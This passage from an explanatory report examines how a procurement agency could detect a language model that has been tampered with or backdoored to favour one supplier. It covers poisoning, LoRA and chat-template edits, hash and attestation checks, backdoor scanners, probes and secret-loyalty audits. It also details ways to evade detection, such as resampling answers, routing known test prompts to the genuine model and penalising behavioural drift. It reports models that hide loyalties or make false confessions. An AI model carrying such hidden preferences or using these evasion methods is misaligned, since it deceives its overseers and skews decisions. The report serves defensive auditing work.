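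CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training the model to comply may have given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. This would be a case of emergent misalignment. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it by training one model with the political material and one without it.

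If the explanation is right, a model can behave as if it had a backdoor even though nobody planted one. So even a preference for D that appears only in arctic tenders would not prove tampering, because the developer's examples might have included many articles about D's work in Norway. Either way, the agency would have reason to stop using the assistant for arctic tenders.

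## Altering or replacing the model after training

Suppose the agency tests its assistant on arctic tenders, finds no preference for D and approves it. The approval covers only the files and settings the testers used, and somebody can change those afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne rank such changes below data poisoning, but their concern is the most advanced general-purpose models, where one poisoned training run could reach every customer. To influence a single tender, an administrator who can modify files and settings on the agency's server doesn't need a training run, and can undo the change once the committee has chosen D.

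### What can change between approval and the answer

The attacker could replace the model's weights with those of another model, or edit them by fine-tuning the model further or adjusting a small number of weights that affect how it completes a particular kind of statement, such as one about B's deliveries. The edited file can have the same name and size as the original.

An adapter, such as a LoRA add-on, leaves the original file untouched, and the software loads it alongside the model. Where the model has a table of weights W, the software uses

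W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much narrower tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The agency might already use an adapter for a good reason, such as teaching the model procurement terms, so a second one on the server might not look odd.

A short program called the chat template assembles the text that the model reads. It usually comes with the weights and can contain conditions, so somebody could rewrite it to insert a sentence in favour of D whenever a conversation mentions the Arctic. This would have the effect of a backdoor without any training. An insider could get a similar effect by adding a system instruction that makes factory ownership decisive. The procurement officer normally sees neither the template nor the system instructions.

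The serving software loads the weights, runs the calculations and picks each word. It may also filter requests, send some to a different model, or store the weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantisation). Companies do these things for ordinary reasons, mostly cost, but any of them can unintentionally change how the model ranks closely matched options.

With a remote service, all these parts are on the provider's computers and the customer sees only a product name, which may cover several products. In 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the general commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic also makes Claude Gov, a version for national security users. The commercial version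 has safeguards that can intervene when they detect activity Anthropic considers harmful, while Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores and cannot affect the model's behaviour. The court found no sign that the agency suspected malice, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. But a customer who tested one version and received the other would be relying on tests of a different system.

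### Checking a downloaded model

An agency that holds the model's files itself can check them for changes with cryptographic hashes. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. Changing one digit in the weights produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

Suppose the agency approves an open model that consists of 14 files, and a friend of D in the IT department later replaces one of them. The check would go like this:

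1. After testing, the evaluators compute the hash of every file, including the chat template and the default settings. The hash of the third weights file begins with 9f2c.
2. They put the 14 hashes in a list and sign it. Signing uses a private key, a secret number that the evaluators keep off the server, to produce a code that depends on both the key and the list.
3. Before the assistant starts, a program on the server checks the signature with the evaluators' public key, which anyone may have. If somebody has edited the list, this check fails.
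4. The program computes the hashes again. Thirteen match, but the third now begins with 41d8, so the program refuses to load the model.

Without the signature, D's friend could replace the hash along with the file. He could also disable the program that does the checking, so the agency needs to protect that program too.

The identity of the signer matters most on model hubs, public websites where people share models. Hershkovitz lists hubs among the places an attacker could plausibly poison, and says that assuring the model supply chain is an unsolved research problem. An attacker could copy a well-known model, edit it, and upload it under a name one letter away from the developer's. If the page displays a hash, the download will match it, because the attacker computed it from the edited file. A signature helps only if the agency got the real developer's public key from somewhere else.

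Many files on model hubs have been modified for innocent reasons. For example, a volunteer may have quantised a large model so that it fits on a smaller computer, and the developer's signature will no longer match the file. The agency then has to trust the volunteer or convert the signed original itself. Files in some older formats can run code while they load, so the agency has to check them before anyone opens them.

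A correct file on the disk doesn't prove that the server is using it. Hardware attestation addresses this with a chip that has a built-in private key. As the machine starts, the chip records the hash of each piece of software before that software runs. The agency sends the machine a new random number, and the chip signs the number together with the recorded hashes. The agency checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an earlier valid response.

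Attestation covers only what the system measures. If the serving software fetches its system instructions from a database after starting, somebody can rewrite them and every recorded hash will still match. The software has to hash the instructions, adapters and template as well. The agency must also trust the company that made the chip.

Hashes, signatures and attestation can prove that the model in use is the approved one, but not that the approved model is sound. If a fine-tuning contractor had already trained the model to favor D before approval, every check would pass and the agency would keep using the biased model.

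### Checking a model behind a remote interface

A customer of a remote service cannot hash the model's files, and the provider could publish the correct hash while running a different model. Attestation can help if the provider offers it and the customer knows which hashes to expect. Otherwise, the customer can only examine the model's answers.

One answer tells the customer very little. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so an honest service can give two different rankings of the same bids. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) therefore treated the question as a comparison of two distributions. The customer collects many answers from the interface and many from a trusted copy of the claimed model, then tests the hypothesis

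H₀: P = Q

where P is the distribution of answers from the trusted copy and Q is the distribution from the interface. If the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain, the customer rejects the hypothesis and concludes that the interface is serving something else. The researchers published a million answers from five models for testing such methods, including answers from quantised versions and from commercial interfaces.

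*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It covered eight model configurations from three services, using four sets of questions. The models one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's own on both competition mathematics and advanced science questions. A separate fingerprinting tool, which measures how much an API's answers differ from those of known models, gave broadly similar results. This is good evidence that customers sometimes get a different model from the one they pay for, although the most likely motive is to save money.

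The researchers used a significance level of 0.05, so the test would wrongly flag an honest service about 5% of the time. If they ran all eight configurations on all four sets of questions, chance alone would produce one or two false alarms in the 32 tests. One flagged result is therefore weak evidence, but the evidence is much stronger if the same model fails on several sets of questions. The researchers also warn that a pass does not certify the service, because the test compares only the answers it samples.

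A tester needs more answers to detect weaker tampering. Suppose an honest assistant puts D first 40% of the time on a particular tender and a tampered one does so 70% of the time. With about 40 answers from each, a standard test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the tampering raises D's share only to 45%, the tester needs about 1,500 answers from each. If the tampering affects only arctic tenders and the tester asks only about desert ones, collecting more answers will not reveal it.

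Even with plenty of answers, a provider that recognises the test questions could send those to the genuine model and everything else to the altered one. The tester also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and the developer of a closed model may hold the only one. *Real Money, Fake Models* could compare the shadow services with the official ones, but that method cannot show whether the official service has changed its own model.

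A customer that does have a copy can check individual answers by feeding them into the copy and seeing whether it would have given each word a similar probability. The match is rarely exact, because computers round their results and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. In a common number format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, since the format cannot hold that many digits. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A busy server groups requests differently from moment to moment, which can change the order of its calculations. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and this changes the rest of the answer.

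A verifier therefore has to accept small differences. A strict limit causes false alarms, and even a rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100 a day on a service that gives a million answers a day. Loosening the limit reduces false alarms but leaves room for tampering, because a provider could always choose D when A and D are almost tied and stay within the limit.

The random choice of words leaves an even larger gap. Take the tender on which the genuine model puts D first 40% of the time. A dishonest provider could generate up to five answers, and send the first one in which D wins. The chance of getting at least one is

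1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

so D would come first in 92% of the answers that the officer receives. The genuine model really did write every one of them, so recomputing the probabilities would reveal nothing. To close this gap, the provider and the customer can agree in advance on the random numbers that the model will use. The customer could also notice the slant statistically, by asking about the same tender many times.

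### Whether a supplier can alter a deployed model

The supplier itself could tamper with a model, and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic brought that possibility before two federal courts. In March 2026, after the disagreement over contract terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth excluded the company under two laws. Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract, gave the reasons for one of these decisions in a four-page memorandum. He claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

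Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing the first two. According to evidence that the District Court treated as undisputed, the company hands the model over to the department or its main contractor and then has no access to it, so it can't see the department's prompts or shut the model down. A deployed model does not change by itself, and updating it means training a new model to replace it. Newsday reported that Anthropic also told the appeals court in Washington, in a filing, that it could not manipulate Claude once it was running on classified military networks.

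The government's position changed. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the department's use of Claude before or during an operation. In his declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that the department's true concern was a poisoned new version, not live access. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque model.

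Hashes and attestation could show that nobody had altered the approved Claude during an operation. They would not expose a poisoned update, because it would arrive from the real supplier with a valid signature. The department would have to find the problem by testing.

Before the department approves a new Claude model, it and outside cloud companies test the model with prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations. The court observed that the government's record contained no discussion of why such testing would fail to find hidden biases. That was a serious gap in the government's legal case, but it does not show that the tests would find such biases. Most black-box audits failed to detect the narrow loyalties that researchers have trained into models.

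Much of the evidence about access comes from a declaration by Anthropic's own head of public-sector business. The court accepted it because the government did not rebut it, but an independent inspection of the installation would be stronger evidence. The finding concerns models installed on national security systems, whereas a company that serves a model from its own computers can normally change the instructions, the software or the model at any time.

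The two courts reached different results mainly because the laws they applied are worded differently. The law before the District Court defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin held that this definition is aimed at covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms gave no reason to expect sabotage. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also noted that many defence technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, so the danger was not specific to Anthropic.

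The law before the appeals court covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The court held 2–1 that a supplier can manipulate a product without a bad motive, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it do, and that otherwise the government could exclude any contractor that enforces lawful terms it dislikes.

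The District Court found that Anthropic cannot technically enforce its usage policy on the department, while the appeals court relied on the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Both can be true. The training Anthropic chooses before delivery may lead the model to refuse a task later, but after delivery the company's ban on particular uses is only a contract term.

AFPI, a policy group that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter important technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor never intends sabotage. This is reasonable as a point about dependence, and it applies to every vendor in the supplier case, but it treats an open restriction and a secret preference as the same kind of risk. The National Law Review warns that under the majority's reading, the government could designate any developer that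 can send out software updates. Such a broad designation would not help the agency identify which of its vendors might have tampered with a model. Neither court found that Anthropic had secretly altered a model.

The case was still open in late November 2026. Foretek (*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026) reports that the government asked the full appeals court on 18 November to refuse a rehearing. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

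An agency that holds its own copy of a model can keep using the old version until it has examined the new one. It could run both versions on the same past tenders, several hundred times on each, and compare how often each supplier wins. If supplier D wins much more often under the new version, the agency has a reason to delay the update. But the new version may rank bids differently because it reads them more accurately, so the agency would still have to find out what caused the change.

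## Auditing training data and models for tampering

A hash check shows only that the files are the approved ones, so the agency has to audit the new version to find out why it favours D. What an auditor can find depends on what they have to work with. A developer has the training data and perhaps an earlier model that it trusts. An agency that runs an open model has the weights, and a customer of a remote service sees only answers. Any of them may also have a suspicion, such as that somebody wants D to win.

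### With the training data

A developer can search the training data for poison before a model learns from it. Nobody can read 10 billion documents, so a program has to filter them, and Banerjee and Aarne argue that even an extraordinarily accurate filter may let enough poison through. Suppose an attacker needs 250 documents in the training set, as in the experiment that made models produce gibberish, and the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. One in 1,000 survives, so the number that must reach the filter is

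250 / 0.001 = 250,000

Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation in tokens. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, they estimate that the attacker would have to supply 287 million, or 0.00029% of the total. If the filter caught only 99% of the poison, 29 million would be enough.

The filter will also flag harmless documents. If it does so 0.1% of the time, it discards 10 million of the 10 billion, and the share of flagged documents that are poison is

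249,750 / (249,750 + 10,000,000) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%

Losing 0.1% of the data would hardly hurt the model, but a filter with a 5% false-positive rate would discard 500 million harmless documents. Banerjee and Aarne leave false positives out of their calculation, though they expect real filters to remove enough good data to make the model worse. The low share of poisoned documents among those flagged, 2.4%, matters more to an investigator who wants to know whether an attack took place. At the 0.1% rate, the filter would flag 10.25 million documents after an attack and 10 million without one, and checking them at one minute each would take one person about 85 working years.

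The calculation assumes that 250 documents are enough, which favours the attacker, since the experiment showed this only for making raw models produce gibberish. It also assumes that every poisoned document has the same one-in-1,000 chance of getting through, which favours the defender. An attacker who knows how the filter works could write documents that nearly always pass, and would then need little more than the original 250. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filters secret, divide knowledge of them among several teams, and regularly plant known bad documents to check that nobody has weakened the filters.

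A second filter would raise the number to 250 million if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but the two would probably miss many of the same documents. For a state, 250,000 is not many, since the German edition of the Pravda network alone published more than three times as many articles in three years.

Some poisoned training data has no visible sign of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects subliminal learning, phantom transfer or inductive backdoors in a dataset. A filter's 99.9% detection rate on ordinary poison doesn't measure how well it detects these. They consider it more tractable to start from a known bad behaviour and look for the training examples responsible. If the agency's assistant favours D, the developer could search for the examples that taught it to, although that search may also fail if the examples never mention D.

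Lamerton and Roger tested a simple form of monitoring on the data they used to train secret loyalties. They drew 100 random conversations from each training mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each one was as training data. The table covers the conversations rated 5, and precision is the share of those that were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the mixture | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned among these | Precision |
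|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The monitor did much better than chance, although the counts are tiny. Samples of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave fewer than half of the poisoned conversations the top rating of 5. Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. But two harmless conversations in each sample also received a 5, so the same rule would probably lead to an investigation of a clean dataset.

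This poison was also unusually easy to recognise, because it encouraged political violence. A conversation that compares four radio suppliers and favours supplier D would not look concerning to anyone. Sampling also would not work at the scale of pretraining. If 250,000 of 10 billion documents are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 0.25% chance of containing a poisoned one.

### With a clean model for comparison

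If the data is missing or too large to search, an auditor may be able to compare the suspect model with one they trust. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next word the same probability. Lamerton and Roger found a divergence below 0.006 nats between their main secret-loyalty models and the originals on ordinary conversations, roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 55% of the time. The models trained on diluted poison differed more, at 0.020 to 0.024 nats, but harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's probabilities, so an auditor could not infer a loyalty from a difference of that size.

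The loyal models differed much more from the originals in conversations that met the activation condition, but an auditor would have to know or guess that condition to make the comparison.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a difference between backdoored and clean models that may show up without the trigger. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each type of attack, they also trained a clean control on the same data without the poison. Backdoored models scored within about 2.5 percentage points of their controls on three standard ability tests. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, models trained to give slanted opinions differed from their controls by up to 10 points. Their scores generally rose, while those of models trained to stop refusing harmful requests fell.

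Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring TruthfulQA scores for signs of tampering. An auditor would need to know what the model would have scored without the poisoned data, and a developer of a large model won't train it twice to find out. The method is more practical for an agency whose contractor has fine-tuned an open model. If the agency distrusts one batch of the contractor's data, it can have a second copy fine-tuned without that batch and compare the two on standard tests and past tenders.

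Comparison is weaker against an attacker who penalises changes in the model's ordinary behaviour during training, as Lamerton and Roger did. When Hughes and colleagues added such a penalty, they mostly failed to plant backdoors that stopped refusals, and the penalty badly damaged the 8-billion-parameter model. But in the smaller models, backdoors that slanted the tone of answers still worked about 68% of the time on average. Slanting the tone is more like biasing advice than stopping refusals is, so this result is not reassuring for the supplier case.

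### With the weights

An auditor with the weights can observe the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Ordinary malware scanners don't help much with this kind of audit. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that they look for malicious code that runs when somebody loads a model file, not for behaviour the model learned in training.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for backdoors. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and it works in four steps:

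1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times, with different settings for choosing words. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned training examples.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary questions. A fragment scores well if the model processes it almost separately from the question, if the model's next words become more predictable, and if the answer departs from the normal one.
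4. It takes the ten best fragments and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to indicate a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%.

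They compared it with two earlier scanners on the fixed-sentence task. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the new scanner detected 83%. One earlier scanner, which reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger, detected 77% but works only if that output is always the same. The other detected 42%, and only when the researchers specified exactly which behaviour to look for.

The Microsoft scanner needs no such hint in its first three steps. The fourth is less general because it needs a rule for what counts as a suspicious change. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one rule for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, and say that others could write rules for other behaviours. A rule for biased advice would be hard to write. If the scanner put "arctic" in front of simple general questions, nothing would prompt an assistant that favours D in arctic tenders to mention D.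 Its answers to real tenders would also differ each time, as an untampered assistant's would.

The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers that a model learned in fine-tuning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its underlying assumption on a backdoor triggered by meaning, specifically an obsessive tone about a fictional series. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one output was related to the backdoor. That output, a question about a Harry Potter title, did not have the tone needed to activate it. The test used one decoding setting and not the full scanner, so it doesn't show that the scanner would fail, but it suggests that a model may rarely reveal a trigger that has no fixed wording.

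Auditors can sometimes expose a compromised model with only an approximate trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single fragment of a five-part trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though a model from another family was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words, placed elsewhere in the request, could also produce the harmful responses. But a substitute word might work because the model's safeguards are generally weak, rather than because the word resembles the trigger.

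Another method uses linear probes to detect when a backdoor activates, without searching for the trigger. A linear probe multiplies each number in one layer of the model's internal activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied such probes to the models from *Sleeper Agents*. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that, given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, a probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid's team trained some of the probes on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger.

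Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes require prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor rarely has. The two accounts are compatible, because a developer may be able to build a probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe can only detect misbehaviour while it is happening. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring an assistant in use than for approving one beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns that the signal a probe relies on may not carry over to another model family or to a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade the probe.

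Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed picture by translating a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is itself a neural network, separate from the model. Ideally, a person can recognise what each feature represents. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features could prevent the switch, and activating some could cause it without the trigger. The researchers already knew the trigger, so an auditor would still have to discover a backdoor before studying it this way.

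The auditing game that Marks and colleagues published in 2025 is one of the closest tests to a real audit. One team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams with different kinds of access tried to discover it. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. The game is better evidence than a scanner test in one respect, because the auditors had not designed the behaviour they were looking for. But it took place in controlled conditions, and auditors who know there is a hidden objective will keep looking for it, whereas an agency's auditors may have nothing to find.

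### With the outputs alone

A customer of a remote service can only query the model. Lamerton and Roger tested five ways of querying their secret-loyalty models, whose principal was a politician. They asked the model outright about its loyalty, wrote the opening of a confession for it to continue, and wrote the opening of supposedly private notes for it to continue. They also removed the chat format and had the model continue a text about its loyalty, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They wrote ten prompts for each technique and ran each prompt three times.

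They repeated these static tests at five levels of knowledge. They also ran 20 conversations per model at each level using Petri, an automated tool in which one model plays users and holds whole conversations with the model under test. The table shows the range of detection rates across techniques for the three main models and the one trained without refusals.

| What the auditor knows | Static tests | Petri |
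|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from untrained models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No clear difference |
| The activation condition | 0% | No clear difference |
| The principal | 0–17% | No clear difference |
| The principal and the condition | 0–33% | Loyalty appeared in 40–70% of conversations |

The zeros are fairly strong evidence against these particular tests. Each model gave 150 answers at each level, so a true detection rate much above 2% is unlikely. The 17% figure is much less certain because it comes from 5 of the 7-billion-parameter model's 30 answers to direct questions. Once the auditor knew the principal, all techniques together detected the loyalty in only 3% to 6% of answers. For the models trained on diluted poison, no single technique exceeded 3.3% at that level.

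A confession counted as a detection only if the model named the right politician, condition and behaviour, because models under this kind of pressure often invent secret loyalties. Another model scored the answers first, and when Lamerton and Roger checked the 106 it had flagged, only 71 were real detections. An agency that asked its assistant whether it secretly favoured D might therefore get a false confession, and would have no known answer to check it against.

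Petri's results have a similar problem. When the auditor knew everything, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model showed loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations, but the original model, which had no loyalty, appeared loyal in 70%. Small models can comply with extreme requests for reasons unrelated to a principal. To separate loyalty from general compliance, Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the principal. The real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scoring measures. In a similar check with the static tests, the detection rate was 18% for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others.

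Some of the audits may have failed because the models didn't display the loyalty often enough to be detected, rather than because of flaws in the audits. The loyalty activated in about 70% of the researchers' own test conversations but much less often in those generated by Petri, and the three models trained on diluted poison displayed it only three times in 300 Petri conversations. An attacker with better training data could produce a loyalty that activates more reliably, which would do more harm but might also be easier to detect.

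Banerjee and Aarne conclude that black-box tests alone are not enough for national security. The experiment supports this conclusion for a preference that depends on hidden conditions, but not for a constant one, which repeated questions can expose.

### With a suspicion about the behaviour or the target

Hughes and colleagues studied an auditor who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no clean model and no knowledge of the trigger. In their simplest method, a look-up, they added each of about 24,000 random entries from the model's vocabulary to about 150 test prompts and ranked the entries by how often they produced the bad behaviour.

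The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger in the candidate list and inserted every candidate at the position the trigger had occupied in training. A real auditor would know neither the trigger nor its position. The method also becomes impractical for longer triggers. Testing 24,000 single entries on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers, and testing every ordered pair of entries would require about 86 billion.

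Some of the first-place rankings mean little. On one model that was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label to safe, so almost anything looked like a trigger. On another, the real trigger ranked 345th because many other words worked better. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious. Rejecting it may be reasonable, but careless safety training could produce the same weakness without any tampering.

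They also tried gradient-based searches, which work much like the algorithm that promoted the coffee machine. They report that three such searches never found the planted trigger, although they describe only two. Instead, the searches found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to bypass its safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

To distinguish jailbreaks from triggers, Hughes and colleagues measured how sensitive the model's behaviour is to its weights. They first find the pattern of internal activity that represents the behaviour, such as refusing a request. A small change in the weights would make this pattern stronger or weaker, and the size of that effect depends on the input. The measure, σ₁, is the greatest change in the effect that a small change in the input can cause. They then compare its value with and without a candidate *c*:

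ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

A low ratio suggests that the candidate makes the model bypass its usual mechanism for refusing. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, planted triggers mostly had low ratios and ordinary jailbreaks had higher ones, so the measure removed most false positives. It can't generate candidates, so it can identify a trigger only if the auditor has already listed it. The cut-off also needs independent testing, since they give it as 0.70 in the method description and 0.80 in the results.

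Auditors can find triggers based on meaning more easily. One backdoor was meant to respond to references to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated it up to 97% of the time because the model had learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. Similarly, an auditor who tested tenders for mountain or polar equipment might find a backdoor meant for tenders for arctic equipment.

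Hughes and colleagues describe an attack called entity steering, which is the case closest to biased advice. They trained models to speak negatively of Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no trigger word in the prompt. Depending on the model, 55% to 100% of answers that discussed him were negative, compared with at most 3% on prompts about other subjects. An auditor would also need to know how often an untampered model would have criticised Musk, which this comparison doesn't show. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because auditors can't find it by searching for trigger words or without already suspecting the target.

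An assistant that disparages B would present the same problem. The only trigger is B's name, and a random list of words is unlikely to include a small radio manufacturer. Even if the list did include B and the assistant criticized it, the criticism might be deserved. The slant may also have no clear location in the weights. When Hughes and colleagues removed parts of their models, backdoors that suppressed refusals weakened faster than general ability did, but slanted sentiment did not. It became more frequent with 90% of the parts removed, although the models had lost most of their other abilities by then.

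The agency has an advantage over a general auditor because it knows who the bidders are. Lamerton and Roger propose testing every combination of plausible principals and conditions, but warn that the number of combinations quickly grows too large. With four suppliers, 50 kinds of tender and 20 conversations for each combination, the agency would need 4,000 conversations, which is affordable. It could give the assistant the same bid under each supplier's name and compare the results, as Lamerton and Roger did with politicians. The test would reveal a bias only if one of the 50 kinds of tender met the condition that triggers it, and 20 conversations per combination would be too few to reveal a small bias.

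Sometimes an auditor knows the bad action and wants to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the bad action, and compared these changes with features from a sparse autoencoder to learn what the changes represented. The method identified the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. This might succeed where direct questions fail, but the auditor would need to verify the stated trigger, since models also make false confessions.

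### Whether success on test backdoors carries over

All of these audits looked for backdoors that researchers had planted, and backdoors planted by an adversary may be harder to find. Most test triggers are short, fixed text, but *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model, or when several small strings appear in different parts of a conversation. Hughes and colleagues are less concerned about the attacks in their benchmark than about triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation, which may be impossible to describe in a few words.

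The test behaviours are easy to recognise too. A non-expert can identify a hostile sentence, a switch to French or a known type of software flaw, whereas a ranking that puts D first may be correct. Researchers also tend to use large amounts of poisoned data. Most of the *ToxScreen* models were trained on data that was 10% poisoned, and Hughes and colleagues cite earlier work showing that detection depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. Real attackers can also adapt to defences. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues benefits when a backdoor reacts to approximate guesses at its trigger, but they acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to react only to the exact trigger.

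Some success may carry over to other backdoors, because any backdoor has to make the model behave differently when its condition holds, and this difference must exist somewhere in the model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* found separate features for detecting the trigger and producing the response, and argues that this separation is the result most likely to apply to other backdoors. This is plausible for fixed triggers, but the study tested only changes of language.

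Attackers also face a trade-off, because a more selective behaviour may be harder to find in the finished model but can leave much more evidence in the training data. The secret loyalties that evaded most black-box audits needed far more training examples than a simple backdoor did. An agency that buys only the finished model cannot use the evidence in the training data, and an insider may have deleted it.

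How much a clean audit result should reassure an agency depends on how well the audit detects backdoors planted by real adversaries. Suppose that 2% of the models an agency considers have a backdoor, and that a scanner finds 88% of them, as Microsoft's did on the fixed-sentence task, without false alarms. Then a model that passes has about a 0.25% chance of being backdoored. If the scanner finds only 10% of real adversaries' backdoors, that chance is 1.8%, barely below the original 2%. No published experiment establishes which detection rate is more realistic, because nobody has a collection of adversaries' backdoors to test on. Blind tests would reduce the uncertainty, especially if one group planted subtle preferences between suppliers in some models, left others clean, and didn't tell the auditors which were which.

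## Noticing tampered recommendations in use

Suppose the assistant passes its audit, staff start using it on real tenders, and in one of the earliest it ranks D first. The officer has no right answer to check this against, since competent evaluators would disagree about the bids. Disagreement with experts doesn't necessarily mean a model is compromised. Air University, which educates US Air Force officers, describes a 2025 thesis in which Andrew Keith had ChatGPT and DeepSeek classify the political objectives of past wars. The study involved no attack, yet the models agreed with a human research team in only 60% and 53% of cases.

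One ranking with D on top therefore doesn't prove that somebody has tampered with the assistant. Evidence of tampering will be a pattern across many rankings, and the agency needs to know what pattern an untampered assistant would produce.

### Measuring a preference between suppliers

The most direct test changes only the supplier names on the bids. The agency takes a past tender with four bids and gives it to the assistant four times, moving the names along by one bid each time, so that every name appears once on every bid. If the assistant's choice depends only on the content, the same bid wins all four times, and D's name is on it once. Over many tenders, D's share of wins should be 25%. The agency also has to replace product names and addresses that identify a supplier. It has to shuffle the order of the bids too, because a bid's place in the list can affect a model's choice.

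Now suppose tampering has raised D's share to 30%. The agency compares two groups of cases that differ only in the names, one with invented suppliers and one with the real ones. The number of cases it needs in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

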